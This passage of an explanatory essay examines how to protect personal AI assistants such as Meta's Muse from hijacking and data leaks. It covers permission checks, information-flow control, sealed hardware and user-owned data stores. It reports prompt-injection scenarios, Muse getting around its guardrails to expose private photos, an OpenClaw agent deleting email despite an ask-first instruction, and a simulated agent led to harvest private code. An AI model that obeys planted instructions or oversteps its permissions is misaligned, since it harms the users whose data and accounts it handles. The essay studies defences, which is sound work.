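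One-time card numbers work in a similar way. When Muse pays the restaurant's deposit through Link, the restaurant receives a number that works only once, so a thief who breaks into its records a month later can't use the number. But the number doesn't protect the first payment. If the restaurant's website is fake, the criminals running it get the $40. Colleen has to approve the purchase, but she would probably do so because the request would be for a dinner she had asked for.

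Link's purchase protection covers damaged or lost items, price drops and returns on eligible purchases, but it does not insure against fraud. Some restaurants keep a card on file in case guests don't turn up, and a card number that has already been used once might fail when the restaurant tries to charge it.

### Sentinel, and the agent that was told to ask first

Sentinel, the program that checks what Muse sends to the internet, runs on the same virtual machine as Muse, but Meta keeps the two apart at the system level. When Muse wants to send Colleen's phone number to the restaurant's website, Sentinel looks for a policy that covers the action, then allows it, blocks it or asks her. Tarek Sheasha, a vice president at Meta, describes Sentinel as something "the agent can't override" in SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026).

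This applies complete mediation to everything that leaves the machine. A scam email might convince the model that the bank needs Colleen's statements, but the model doesn't control the connection. The protection is weaker for transfers that a policy already allows. If Colleen had given standing permission to email Ruth, a check of the address alone would let through a message containing the blood test result.

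Meta had planned to release Muse in April but delayed it to improve its security. Vishal Shah, a vice president, told Katie Paul of Reuters that the extra work had allowed it to "hit the minimum bar". In the week of the launch, employees testing Muse still reported serious problems. In one case, a user asked Muse to identify toys in pictures from a child's birthday party, and it got around its guardrails and exposed the user's private iCloud photos. Meta did not comment on the incident, so it is unclear which guardrail failed.

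Just before the launch, Meta also had to fix a flaw that could have let a Muse user break out of the virtual machine and reach sensitive internal databases, according to *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026). Checks on the virtual machine's internet traffic do little to stop an attacker who has escaped it.

More flaws came to light after the launch. *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (Reuters, 2026) describes one that an outside researcher reported to Meta for a reward and that could have given an attacker access to a user's virtual machine. *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that in November researchers found a series of flaws that let a single malicious web page expose a user's private chats. A checkpoint outside the model can have bugs like any other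 software.

Summer Yue told her OpenClaw agent to ask before acting, but that limit was only an instruction, and the agent began deleting her email anyway. By her account, the inbox was so large that the software condensed the conversation to make room and lost her instruction in the process.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) explains why the safety instructions in OpenClaw's text files fail. Nothing enforces them, and text that arrives later can override them. OpenClaw and the three similar programs the paper examines all enforced their limits on file access at the same privilege level as the part that processes incoming text, so someone who takes over that part may be able to get past the limits too.

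They recommend treating the model the way an operating system treats an untrusted user. The user can request anything, but the core of the system decides what to allow. If Yue's rule had been a setting in the software that carried out the deletions, the software would still have asked her first, even if the model had forgotten the rule.

OpenClaw can run its tools in an isolated container, but the owner has to turn this on, according to Sophos, a security company. OpenClaw's documentation warns that the container is "not a perfect security boundary". The container would not have protected Yue's email, because the messages were in an online account that the agent had permission to change.

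### Approving by reflex

Asking the user for permission works only if the user reads the request. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, used to ask for permission at each step, and Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of the requests. Saltzer and Schroeder anticipated this problem in 1975 with another of their principles, that protection must be easy enough to use that people routinely apply it correctly.

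The 93% figure doesn't measure how often people approved something dangerous. Parkinson and colleagues list the approval rate for malicious requests among the things researchers still need to measure. Most of the approvals were probably right, because programmers mostly want the assistant to continue. But somebody who has approved 13 requests in a row has little reason to read the fourteenth carefully.

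Asking the user for permission less often helps, as does asking more specific questions. The user would answer "Allow access to Gmail?" the same way whether the assistant was writing to Ruth or to a thief, but "Send your free evenings next week to Ruth?" is easy to judge. To ask the specific question, the software has to know which data is about to go where. It should work this out without relying on the assistant, because a hijacked assistant will give an innocent explanation. Parkinson and colleagues recommend building each request from facts that the trusted part of the system holds, such as the task and the permission in question, rather than from the assistant's account.

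### Tracking where the data goes

Information-flow control labels data by source and sensitivity and blocks any transfer the labels forbid. Computer scientists worked out the theory in the 1970s. CaMeL, a system from 2025, adapted it to AI agents by dividing the work between two models.

One model sees only Colleen's request. It writes a short program that finds her free evenings, emails Ruth, gets a date from Ruth's reply and books a table. The other model reads the reply, but it has no tools and can return only the date. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and refuses any transfer that a fixed policy forbids. If Ruth's email contained a hidden instruction to forward Colleen's bank messages, only the second model would read it, and that model can't forward anything.

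CaMeL's weakness is that it writes the program before anyone has answered, so if Ruth proposes lunch, the program may have no step for that. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) cites a result in which CaMeL completed none of the 60 tasks in AgentDyn, a test with many unexpected turns. In the paper's own trial on AgentDojo, a set of 97 more predictable tasks, CaMeL completed fewer than an unprotected agent. The researchers were testing CaMeL as a competitor to their own system, and they ran it on the older GPT-5 because it did much worse on GPT-5.6 Sol, the newer model they used for everything else.

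Their system, GAAP, lets the plan change along the way. For the dinner, it would work like this:

1. Colleen refers to private facts by name, such as "my phone number". GAAP keeps the number itself in a store that the model cannot read.
2. The model writes a plan in numbered steps. Each step either uses a tool or chooses between two paths.
3. GAAP runs the plan and labels each piece of data with its source. Anything derived from labelled data gets the same label. If the plan chooses a path based on a private fact, every step until the paths meet again gets that label too, because an outsider could otherwise guess the fact from what the assistant did next.
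4. Before a step sends anything out, GAAP checks whether Colleen has already allowed or refused to share that data with that recipient. If she has done neither, it asks her and usually saves the answer.
5. GAAP records what it has sent to each recipient and labels whatever comes back. If the restaurant's confirmation could include Colleen's phone number, forwarding it to Ruth counts as sharing the number.

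If Ruth proposes lunch, GAAP checks that the company running the model may see her reply, and then the model writes a new plan. A hidden instruction in the reply could influence that plan. But if the plan included sending a bank message to a stranger's address, GAAP would find no permission to send that message there and would ask Colleen. If she said no, the message would not be sent.

Stanley and colleagues tried seven attacks on each of 20 tasks. They compared GAAP with an unprotected agent, an agent supervised by an AI judge, and Conseca, in which a separate AI model writes a policy for each task. All seven attacks got data out of the unprotected agent in at least one task, five got past both the judge and Conseca, and none got past GAAP.

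However, GAAP is slower and more expensive. The table gives averages for the 157 tasks in AgentDojo and AgentDyn, using GPT-5.6 Sol at its current prices.

| | Unprotected agent | GAAP |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per task | $0.18 | $0.51 |
| Time per task | 28 seconds | 188 seconds |

GAAP costs more mainly because the model writes steps for several possible outcomes and the assistant uses only some of them. On AgentDojo, CaMeL's model wrote almost twice as much text as GAAP's. Running all 97 tasks still cost less with CaMeL ($12) than with GAAP ($22), but only because CaMeL ran on GPT-5, which is cheaper than the GPT-5.6 Sol model GAAP used. At GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, CaMeL would have cost about $39.

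At ten tasks a day, GAAP would add about $100 a month to the cost of running Colleen's assistant, five times the price of the ChatGPT subscription that includes a dot. Prices for AI models tend to fall, and Stanley and colleagues suggest ways to shorten the plans. For now, the cost is one reason a company might not offer this protection to everyone.

The perfect score also depended on the user making no mistakes when answering GAAP's questions. Where possible, the researchers answered them automatically from a list of what the user would allow, so nobody approved an attack by reflex. GAAP guarantees that private data doesn't leave without approval, but it can't guarantee that the approval is sensible.

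GAAP averaged 1.5 questions per task, compared with 3.8 when it did not save earlier answers. Conseca averaged only 0.2, because its AI model often classified sharing as safe without user input. For Colleen's ten daily tasks, that would mean 15 questions from GAAP or two from Conseca. The number from GAAP should fall as it saves more of her answers, but probably more slowly than in the test. There, 80 of the 100 tasks were AI-written variations on the other 20, so the same questions came up more often than they would in a normal week.

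GAAP asks better questions when somebody has described each service to it well. If it has a good description of the email service, it can ask whether to share a single file with a single address. Otherwise, it might ask whether to share all the user's files with everyone the service can reach. Stanley and colleagues say a description takes minutes to write, and they hope volunteers will build a public library of them. That could work for services that software contacts through a fixed set of commands, but Muse and dots also use ordinary websites through a browser, and a small restaurant's booking page is unlikely to have a description.

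GAAP also protects only the secrecy of data, so a hidden instruction could still cancel the dinner or delete the calendar. GAAP would not have saved Yue's email. Nor does it hide what the user types in the request from the AI company. If Colleen typed that she couldn't do Thursday because of her second blood test, the company would see that.

### Harmless permissions that combine

Checking permissions one at a time can miss the danger of combining them. None of the permissions for the dinner is alarming alone, but together they complete the lethal trifecta, because the assistant reads Colleen's private calendar, opens a reply that somebody else wrote and sends messages. Under Meta's guideline for developers, the Agents Rule of Two, an agent should not have all three in one session unless someone supervises it.

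Permissions can also combine across assistants. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, treats two agents as connected if one can write to a place that the other reads. The paper is about companies, but the definition would also apply to assistants that share a family calendar. If Neil's assistant can add entries and Colleen's can read them, anyone who hijacks Neil's assistant can leave instructions for Colleen's. Parisel also points out that an agent with no access to sensitive data may still be able to approve someone else's access. He offers a way to map such connections and illustrates it with an invented company, but he reports no measurements.

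Parkinson and colleagues propose a way to limit combinations while a task is running, which they call elastic least privilege. The agent starts with very few permissions and borrows more, up to a maximum that its owner sets. Each loan has a time limit and a price, and the price comes out of a budget that slowly refills:

cost per minute = s × sum of (h × w)

Here w is the power of each borrowed permission, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for changing settings. The h starts at 1 and rises if the agent keeps making requests, so a burst of them soon becomes expensive. The s rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination:

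s = 1 ÷ (1 − share of the combination already held)

Suppose the forbidden combination is the lethal trifecta, and the assistant makes too few requests to raise h. When it borrows permission to read Colleen's calendar, it holds one of the three parts, so s is 1.5 and it uses 1.5 units of budget a minute. If it then borrows permission to send email, it holds two parts, so s rises to 3 and it uses 3 × (1 + 3), or 12, units a minute. The permission to send email lapses after 20 minutes. When the assistant then asks to read Ruth's reply, which would complete the combination, the system refuses, however much budget is left.

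Returning the calendar permission wouldn't help, because the assistant has already seen the calendar, and the system counts every permission the assistant has held since the session began. This is sensible protection against theft, but it also blocks an ordinary dinner booking. Parkinson and colleagues suggest either having Colleen approve that single step or having a trusted program pass only the cleaned-up result, such as "Thursday at seven, two people", to a new session that has seen neither her calendar nor her mail.

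Parkinson and colleagues have not tested this with a real AI model. In a short simulation of the GitHub example, a hidden instruction told the agent to collect the user's private code and publish it. The system blocked all publishing, but the agent still got read access to eight private projects, for 11 to 18 minutes each, before the budget ran out and the system revoked the permissions. The researchers chose the numbers to illustrate the design. Because data can leak in seconds, they would ban any irreversible action or require separate approval for it, rather than rely on the budget.

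It is also unclear whether AI models would respond to the prices. Models don't seem to choose weaker tools by default. In one study that Parkinson and colleagues cite, 6 of 11 AI agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases. If a model ignored the prices, the bans and the budget would still work, but the model would run out of budget sooner and interrupt the user more often.

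Noyan also tried banning risky pairs of permissions, such as reading a database and contacting websites. The bans made no difference while the task-predicting model was working, because it never granted a forbidden pair. Without that model, the bans removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the risk points in three of the six departments, but also blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 would have used at most one permission from the forbidden pair. Enforcing the bans when permissions are used, rather than when they are granted, would therefore have blocked hardly any of these tasks, though Noyan did not test this.

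*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, also recommends a check at each use. It names limits on combined permissions as one of the two main unsolved problems.

### What a narrower assistant gives up

Limiting an assistant can reduce the number of tasks it completes. GAAP's success rate was about 10% lower than the unprotected agent's on AgentDyn, though the two performed about equally on AgentDojo. Some failures happened because the model had written its plan too rigidly. In one case, the plan ruled out a second checkout attempt, so when the shop asked for a one-time code and another attempt, the purchase never went through. The same problem could occur if a restaurant texted Colleen a code.

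In return for the limits, Colleen could get a higher break-even. Without them, the assistant prevented $150 of losses a year and put $15,000 at risk, so her break-even was 1.0%. Suppose the limits cut what a hijacker could reach during one task to $3,000 and made the assistant a tenth less effective against fraud, so that it prevented $135. Her break-even would rise to 4.5%.

The gain would be much smaller if some captors logged in as Colleen, because they could still reach all $15,000. If half the captures happened this way, the average loss would be $9,000 and the break-even 1.5%. If all of them did, the break-even would be 0.9%, slightly worse than with no limits. These numbers are invented, but they show that the value of the limits depends mostly on who the attackers are.

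### Attackers who pass as the user

Every control described here follows the user's instructions, and the software identifies the user by an unlocked phone, a login or a token. Neil has the phone, so if Sentinel asked whether to email Colleen's clinic results to him, he would be the one to tap yes. GAAP would be worse, because it might save his answer and stop asking. Colleen could find the transfer in GAAP's record and cancel the permission, but only if she thought to look. Neil may not need to send anything, since he can ask the assistant a question and read the answer on the screen. GAAP wouldn't check that answer, because it checks only what goes to outside parties.

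A thief can impersonate the user remotely. In September 2026, the security researcher Patrick Wardle showed that malware on a Mac could steal the token that controls Muse (Columbus, 2026, *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility*). The malware ran under the owner's account and needed no special permissions. It changed a hidden setting so that Muse's dictation feature sent its traffic, including the token, to the attacker. In a demonstration, Wardle used a hijacked session to locate a linked iPhone in Barcelona. Meta fixed the app within a day. The thief could give Muse orders without knowing any passwords, so the attack did not involve Muse's own password store.

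A robber who forces Colleen to approve a payment also gets past these limits, and so does an investigator who uses an order to get the stored records from the provider. Sealed hardware that hides the data from the provider is a separate defence. The limits also don't apply to whoever receives the data, so once Colleen has let the assistant give her phone number to the restaurant, no label controls what the restaurant does with it.

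Permissions that expire would still help somewhat at home. If the assistant's access to the clinic's website had ended when it booked the second blood test, Neil would not find an open session there at two in the morning. He would have to log in himself, and the clinic might send Colleen an alert. He could still read the assistant's note about the test, because ending its access to the website doesn't delete its notes.

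## Keeping the provider from reading the user's data

Even with narrower permissions, the note about Colleen's blood test stays on her provider's servers. A thief who breaks into them, a dishonest employee or an investigator with a legal order can read it without access to her phone. The alternatives are to store the data somewhere else or in a form the provider can't read.

| Where the data sits | Who can read it | Whom a court can order to hand it over | What one successful attack yields |
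|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's ordinary servers | The provider, and anyone who gets its keys | The provider | Up to every customer's data |
| The user's own device | Anyone who can unlock or infect the device | The user | One household's data |
| Sealed hardware in the cloud, with a key the user holds | The user and the software inside | The user, since the provider has only scrambled data | One user's data after a stolen login, or many users' after a flaw in the shared design |
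| A store the user owns, which the AI queries | The user, perhaps the store's host, and the AI company for whatever its model asks for | The user, the host, or the AI company for what it kept | The whole store after a stolen login, or only the answers after a break-in at the AI company |

### What Meta can see in Secure VM

Meta gives each Muse user a virtual machine, which it calls Secure VM. Meta's policies forbid the company from looking inside, but it technically could, Meta vice president David Singleton told Wired (SiliconANGLE). Such a policy restrains honest employees, but it does not stop a thief with an administrator's access, and a court can override it.

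*How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) states that Muse also sends "limited data" off the machine for telemetry and for running the AI model. Meta keeps conversations out of its advertising systems but may train its models on them unless the user opts out. *Meta's new motto* (Fried, 2026) reports that Meta expects to earn money from Muse through a small fee on transactions, which gives it less reason to mine the data than it has on Facebook.

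Separate machines are supposed to protect users from each other. The flaws that Meta's engineers found shortly before launch were "escapes", which let someone inside one virtual machine reach the computer running it or other users' machines. One anonymous Meta employee told Koebler that many senior engineers considered a massive data breach inevitable. Meta replied that it was proud of its work on security. It offers up to $300,000 to anyone who reports an escape, its highest reward for a flaw in Muse.

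The reward for an attacker is large because one attack can reach so many people's data. People downloaded Muse about 2.8 million times in its first two weeks, according to an estimate in The Express Tribune's *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* (2026). The LastPass thefts show how small amounts per person add up. TRM traced $35 million in losses to a breach of 30 million vaults, which is little more than a dollar per vault and too little to justify breaking into one person's computer.

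### Notes on the user's own device

If Colleen's notes were on her own computer, a thief would have to attack her individually, and an investigator would have to come to her. Google, for example, says it can't answer geofence warrants now that users' own devices hold their location records. Police can still search a home, as the FBI did in Heppner's case, but the owner usually knows about it.

Notes stored on a user's computer don't stay entirely there if the model runs elsewhere, as it usually does with OpenClaw. Keeping all the data at home requires a model that can run on a home computer, and such models are weaker.

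The owner also becomes responsible for her own security. Infostealers already search home computers in bulk, so moving the notes home replaces a small chance of a theft affecting millions with a possibly larger chance of a theft affecting her. If her laptop broke, she would lose the assistant's memory unless she had a backup, and if the backup is in the cloud, someone has to hold its encryption key. Home may also be the worst place for the notes because Neil is in the house.

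### Sealed hardware, step by step

A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor, meant to let a company's computers work on data that the company can't read. The processor encrypts data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it only inside the sealed part, so an administrator who copies the memory gets unreadable data.

The user also needs to know that the remote machine is sealed. Attestation sends the user's device cryptographic proof of which software that machine is running. When the machine starts, its processor computes a fingerprint, called a measurement, of the software it loads and signs it with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* explains that the user then gets this information from the chip rather than from its operator.

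Meta already uses this technology in WhatsApp. Its Private Processing system lets an AI model summarise messages that Meta's servers otherwise can't read. Meta describes these steps:

1. The phone gets an anonymous credential, which proves that it is running the real WhatsApp without revealing whose phone it is.
2. The phone connects through a relay that another company runs, so Meta doesn't see the phone's internet address.
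3. The sealed machine sends its attestation. The phone compares the fingerprint with a public log of approved software, which a third company hosts, and sends nothing if they don't match.
4. The phone and the sealed machine agree on a temporary encryption key. The phone encrypts the messages with it, and only the sealed machine can decrypt them.
5. The AI model writes the summary inside the sealed machine, which sends it back encrypted. The machine stores no messages and loses access to them when the session ends.

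The relay also prevents an attacker who has secretly tampered with one machine from steering a chosen person's messages to it. If Meta ran a thousand machines, each request would have about a one in a thousand chance of reaching the compromised one.

Attestation proves which software is running, but not that it is harmless. If the approved version copied every message to a database, the phone would still accept it, so outsiders must be able to inspect what Meta publishes. *Meta AI's Incognito Chat*, an opinion essay about a private chatbot that Meta built on the same system, praises the design but criticizes Meta for only partly delivering the access it promised researchers.

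### What the auditors found

The security company Trail of Bits examined Private Processing before its launch. It spent two engineer-weeks on the design and six on the system as Meta had installed it, then reviewed the code. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* reports 28 issues, eight of them high severity, and explains four in detail. In each of those four, the phone could receive a valid attestation from a system that was not safe.

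One vulnerability involved a settings file that the machine loaded after the processor had taken the machine's fingerprint. An insider at Meta could have added a line telling the machine to load their own code, which could then have sent every message to a secret server. The fingerprint would still have matched. Meta now limits which characters the settings can contain and checks for dangerous settings.

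The second problem involved the list of hardware that a virtual machine receives when it starts. The list comes from the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines on a server, and the fingerprint didn't cover it. A malicious hypervisor could have listed a fake device with permission to read the sealed memory, including messages and encryption keys. Meta wrote a new startup program that verifies the list, so tampering now changes the fingerprint.

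AMD, which makes the processors, regularly fixes security holes in their firmware, the built-in software that does the sealing. WhatsApp used to check that the firmware was up to date, but it relied on the version number that the firmware itself reported, so an attacker could have run an old version with known holes and reported a newer one. WhatsApp now checks the version against a certificate that AMD has signed.

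The last flaw was that the attestation didn't show when the machine had produced it. An attacker who broke into a sealed machine once could have saved its attestation and keys, then used them indefinitely on a fake server anywhere in the world to impersonate the machine to every phone that connected. Each attestation now includes a random number that the phone picks for that connection, so an old one doesn't work.

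Meta fixed 16 of the 28 issues completely and four partly before launch. It left the other eight, all low-severity or informational, and gave its reasons for each. Trail of Bits concluded that the flaws came from how Meta built the system, not from the idea of sealed hardware, and it expects other companies to make the same mistakes. The fixes help WhatsApp's users, but the first users of the next sealed product may face similar flaws, since Meta's system had eight serious ones even though its builders had made privacy their main goal.

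### Attacks on the machine itself

Software fixes don't help much against someone who can open the server. Trail of Bits notes that AMD's design doesn't fully protect against advanced physical attacks, and researchers published several in 2025. In one of them, Battering RAM, the attacker fits a roughly $50 circuit board between the processor and a memory module. The board behaves normally while the machine starts, then redirects the processor's reads and writes, which exposes sealed memory on some Intel chips and defeats attestation on some AMD chips.

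TEE.fail, another attack from that year, works on newer memory with equipment costing under $1,000. It records the encrypted traffic between processor and memory. The same data written to the same place always looks the same when encrypted, so the attacker can find patterns and work out secrets. The researchers recovered the keys that Intel chips use to sign attestations, which an attacker can use to sign false attestations.

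The equipment is cheap, but the access is hard to get. Battering RAM requires the attacker to install the board by hand, and TEE.fail also requires control of the server's operating system. The LastPass thieves worked over the internet, so they could not have carried out either attack. A data-centre technician or a government that seized the server might be able to.

If phones trusted every genuine chip, an attacker could bypass the data centre by buying a chip and extracting its key at home. Trail of Bits raised the question of which processors phones should trust. Meta added controls and now publishes the identities of its authorised machines in an outside log, so an attacker needs a chip that is on that list.

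Meta also acknowledges gaps in the graphics processors that run the AI model. According to *Meta AI's Incognito Chat*, the hardware now in use encrypts neither the processors' memory nor the links between them. The essay treats these risks as acceptable because exploiting them takes a sophisticated attack, not just a subpoena or an insider's database password. That seems right for most people, but someone a government wants to watch has more reason to worry.

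### Whether Confidential VM has arrived

At Muse's launch in September, Meta promised a second version, Muse Confidential VM, for "later this year". It would encrypt the whole machine, including the user's data and conversations, with a key only the user holds. SiliconANGLE adds that each machine would run in a trusted execution environment and that users would manage the keys locally. According to Fried, Mark Zuckerberg wrote in August that people should have a mode in which even Meta "cannot see or grant access to your information".

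Fried described the product as "soon-to-be-available" on 25 September, and no report of its release seems to have appeared by late November. Meta told Axios that it was aiming for the end of the year. Until the product ships, Muse users have only Secure VM, whose contents Meta is technically able to read.

Confidential VM would protect users' data from thieves as well as from Meta. A thief who escaped from one user's virtual machine into the computer running it would find the memory of the other virtual machines encrypted. A thief who copied the backups, as happened at LastPass, would get data that Meta's keys couldn't unlock.

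Muse works while its owner sleeps, which creates a problem that WhatsApp's design doesn't have to solve. The sealed machine can hold the key in its protected memory while it runs, but needs the key again whenever it restarts. *Disk encryption using attestation for Confidential VMs*, a 2026 talk at the Linux conference All Systems Go!, proposes a separate key service that releases a disk's key only after the machine has proved its identity by attestation. Colleen's phone could do that job for Muse, but if the machine restarted at 3 a.m. with her phone switched off, her assistant would stop until morning. Meta could avoid the interruption by running the key service itself, but then it would hold the key. Its announcement doesn't explain how it would handle restarts.

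Two of Private Processing's protections would also be hard to keep. WhatsApp's sealed machine doesn't keep the messages after each request, but an assistant that kept nothing between requests would be much less useful. Phones running WhatsApp connect anonymously to whichever machine is free, whereas a Muse user has her own machine, which Meta presumably has to match to her account. Someone able to tamper with the hardware could then target her machine.

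The AI model needs sealing too, because in Secure VM, Muse sends text out of the virtual machine for the model to process. If Meta sealed Colleen's virtual machine but ran the model on ordinary servers, it could read her notes whenever the assistant used them. Meta's promise covers conversations, which implies that it will seal both the virtual machine and the model, as it does for WhatsApp.

### A store that belongs to the user

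The security expert Bruce Schneier wants to take personal data away from AI companies and keep it in a separate store. He argues that building AI systems and protecting data are separate skills, and that AI companies focus on how well their models perform. Specialists could improve the store's security without waiting for the AI companies, and the user could let several companies' models use the data.

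Schneier wants users to control who sees which parts of the store, withdraw access quickly and see who has looked. He also cares about integrity, meaning that the data is accurate and nobody has secretly changed it. An attacker can do harm by changing a store as well as by reading it. If Colleen could see where each entry came from and correct it, she would have a chance of catching a scammer's phone number saved as her bank's. Schneier has a stake in the idea because he works on this kind of data store at a company called Inrupt. He concedes that it must be easy enough for people with no security training to use.

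Separation has limits because the AI still has to see whatever data it uses. If the assistant requests a year of bank records from the store to check one email, the AI company receives all of them. The less data the store releases for each request, the better it protects people. The store is also a concentrated target itself.

Maeda, Asai and colleagues at SoftBank and several other Japanese organisations tested in *Puda* (2026) how little of a user's data an outside AI needs. Their browser extension records the pages a person visits, and a program under the user's control turns the record into three versions. The first lists the pages with summaries, the second contains only keywords, and the third contains only categories from a fixed list. The user chooses which version the AI receives. A keyword could name a disease or a small town, but the category version can't contain anything outside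 the fixed list.

Eight volunteers browsed the web as 20 invented people with interests such as golf, camping and K-pop. An AI travel planner then proposed trips for each invented person. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model behind the planner, also rated the plans from 1 to 5 for how well they fitted the person's tastes, how fresh the ideas were and how sound the reasons were.

| What the travel planner received | Average score |
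|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 2.28 |
| Basic profile (name, age, gender, address) | 3.30 |
| Profile and categories, from a list of 810 | 4.20 |
| Profile and keywords, at the best setting | 4.27 |
| Profile and detailed browsing history | 4.32 |

With categories in place of the full browsing history, the planner achieved 97.2% of the full-history score. That percentage overstates the categories' contribution, because the planner scored 3.30 with only the profile. Browsing history added 1.02 points to that score, and categories captured 0.90 of them, or 88%. This is still a good result for a version that leaves out every page the person visited.

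The AI judge's ratings agreed only moderately with those of human raters, with correlations of about 0.5. Maeda and colleagues designed the part that controls access but didn't build it. They also used a cloud model, GPT-5 nano, to choose the categories, because the task involved more text than many models on personal devices can handle. An outside company's model therefore processed the detailed history that the design is supposed to keep on the user's own devices. The researchers expect small models to become capable of this task.

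Travel suggestions are also an easy case, because a category like "likes hot springs" is enough to plan a weekend. But Colleen's assistant caught the fake bank alert by looking for a particular $2,400 payment, and a category would not have shown whether that payment existed. For tasks like that, the store would have to answer narrow questions, such as whether a payment of that size left the account today, so that the assistant learns one fact without receiving the bank records.

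### Lost keys and unseen abuse

If only Colleen holds the key, investigators who order her provider to hand over her data will receive it scrambled. They could still get her emails from Google and her payment records from her bank, but not the assistant's notes that connect them. A government could respond by ordering the company to change the product, as Britain did with Apple's encrypted backups.

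Sealing the data from the provider leaves most other routes of attack open. Malware on her phone can read whatever she can, a hijacked assistant still has its permissions, and Neil still has the passcode. If three-quarters of all captures came through users' own devices, logins and inboxes (an invented share), perfect sealing would cut q by only a quarter. It would help most against the largest thefts, because a single break-in at the provider could no longer expose everyone.

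She could also lose the key. A provider that can't read the data can't restore it either, so if she drops her phone in a lake, she could lose two years of the assistant's memory. A recovery code on paper would let her restore it, but Neil could find the code and use it to read her data. If the provider keeps a spare key, she again has to trust it not to read the data.

Sealing also hides users' misconduct. Chatbot companies normally run automatic checks on conversations and have staff review some of them. In Muse, separate models check the main model's inputs and outputs for dangerous uses and signs of prompt injection (Sheasha). Those checks could run inside a sealed machine and block requests there, but Meta wouldn't know when they did. Someone who was refused help with a crime could keep rephrasing the request without having his account closed.

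*Meta AI's Incognito Chat* defends this trade-off. If the machine sent suspicious conversations to human reviewers, the company would again hold readable copies that a thief could steal or a court could demand. Users also couldn't predict what would trigger a report, because an AI model would decide, so someone asking about a worrying symptom might hold back. OpenAI, by contrast, is planning encryption that would rely on automated checks but keep human review for "serious misuse and critical risks", such as threats to someone's life.

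The essay's argument is persuasive for a person typing questions into a chatbot. But an assistant that sends emails and spends money can do more harm, and its owner may be the victim. If a criminal hijacked 10,000 sealed assistants with the same email, the provider couldn't search their conversations for the pattern and might learn of the attack only from complaints. A sealed machine could report only a daily count of blocked attacks, without revealing what anyone had written. That would help the provider notice a wave of failed attempts, but the count would miss attacks that succeeded.

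Colleen would also lose a source of evidence. If Neil searched her assistant for messages to a lawyer and then erased the conversation, her provider would have no readable copy to give the police. The police could ask the provider to preserve the encrypted disk, and Colleen could unlock it with her own key, but this would recover the conversation only if it was still on the disk and Neil hadn't taken the key.
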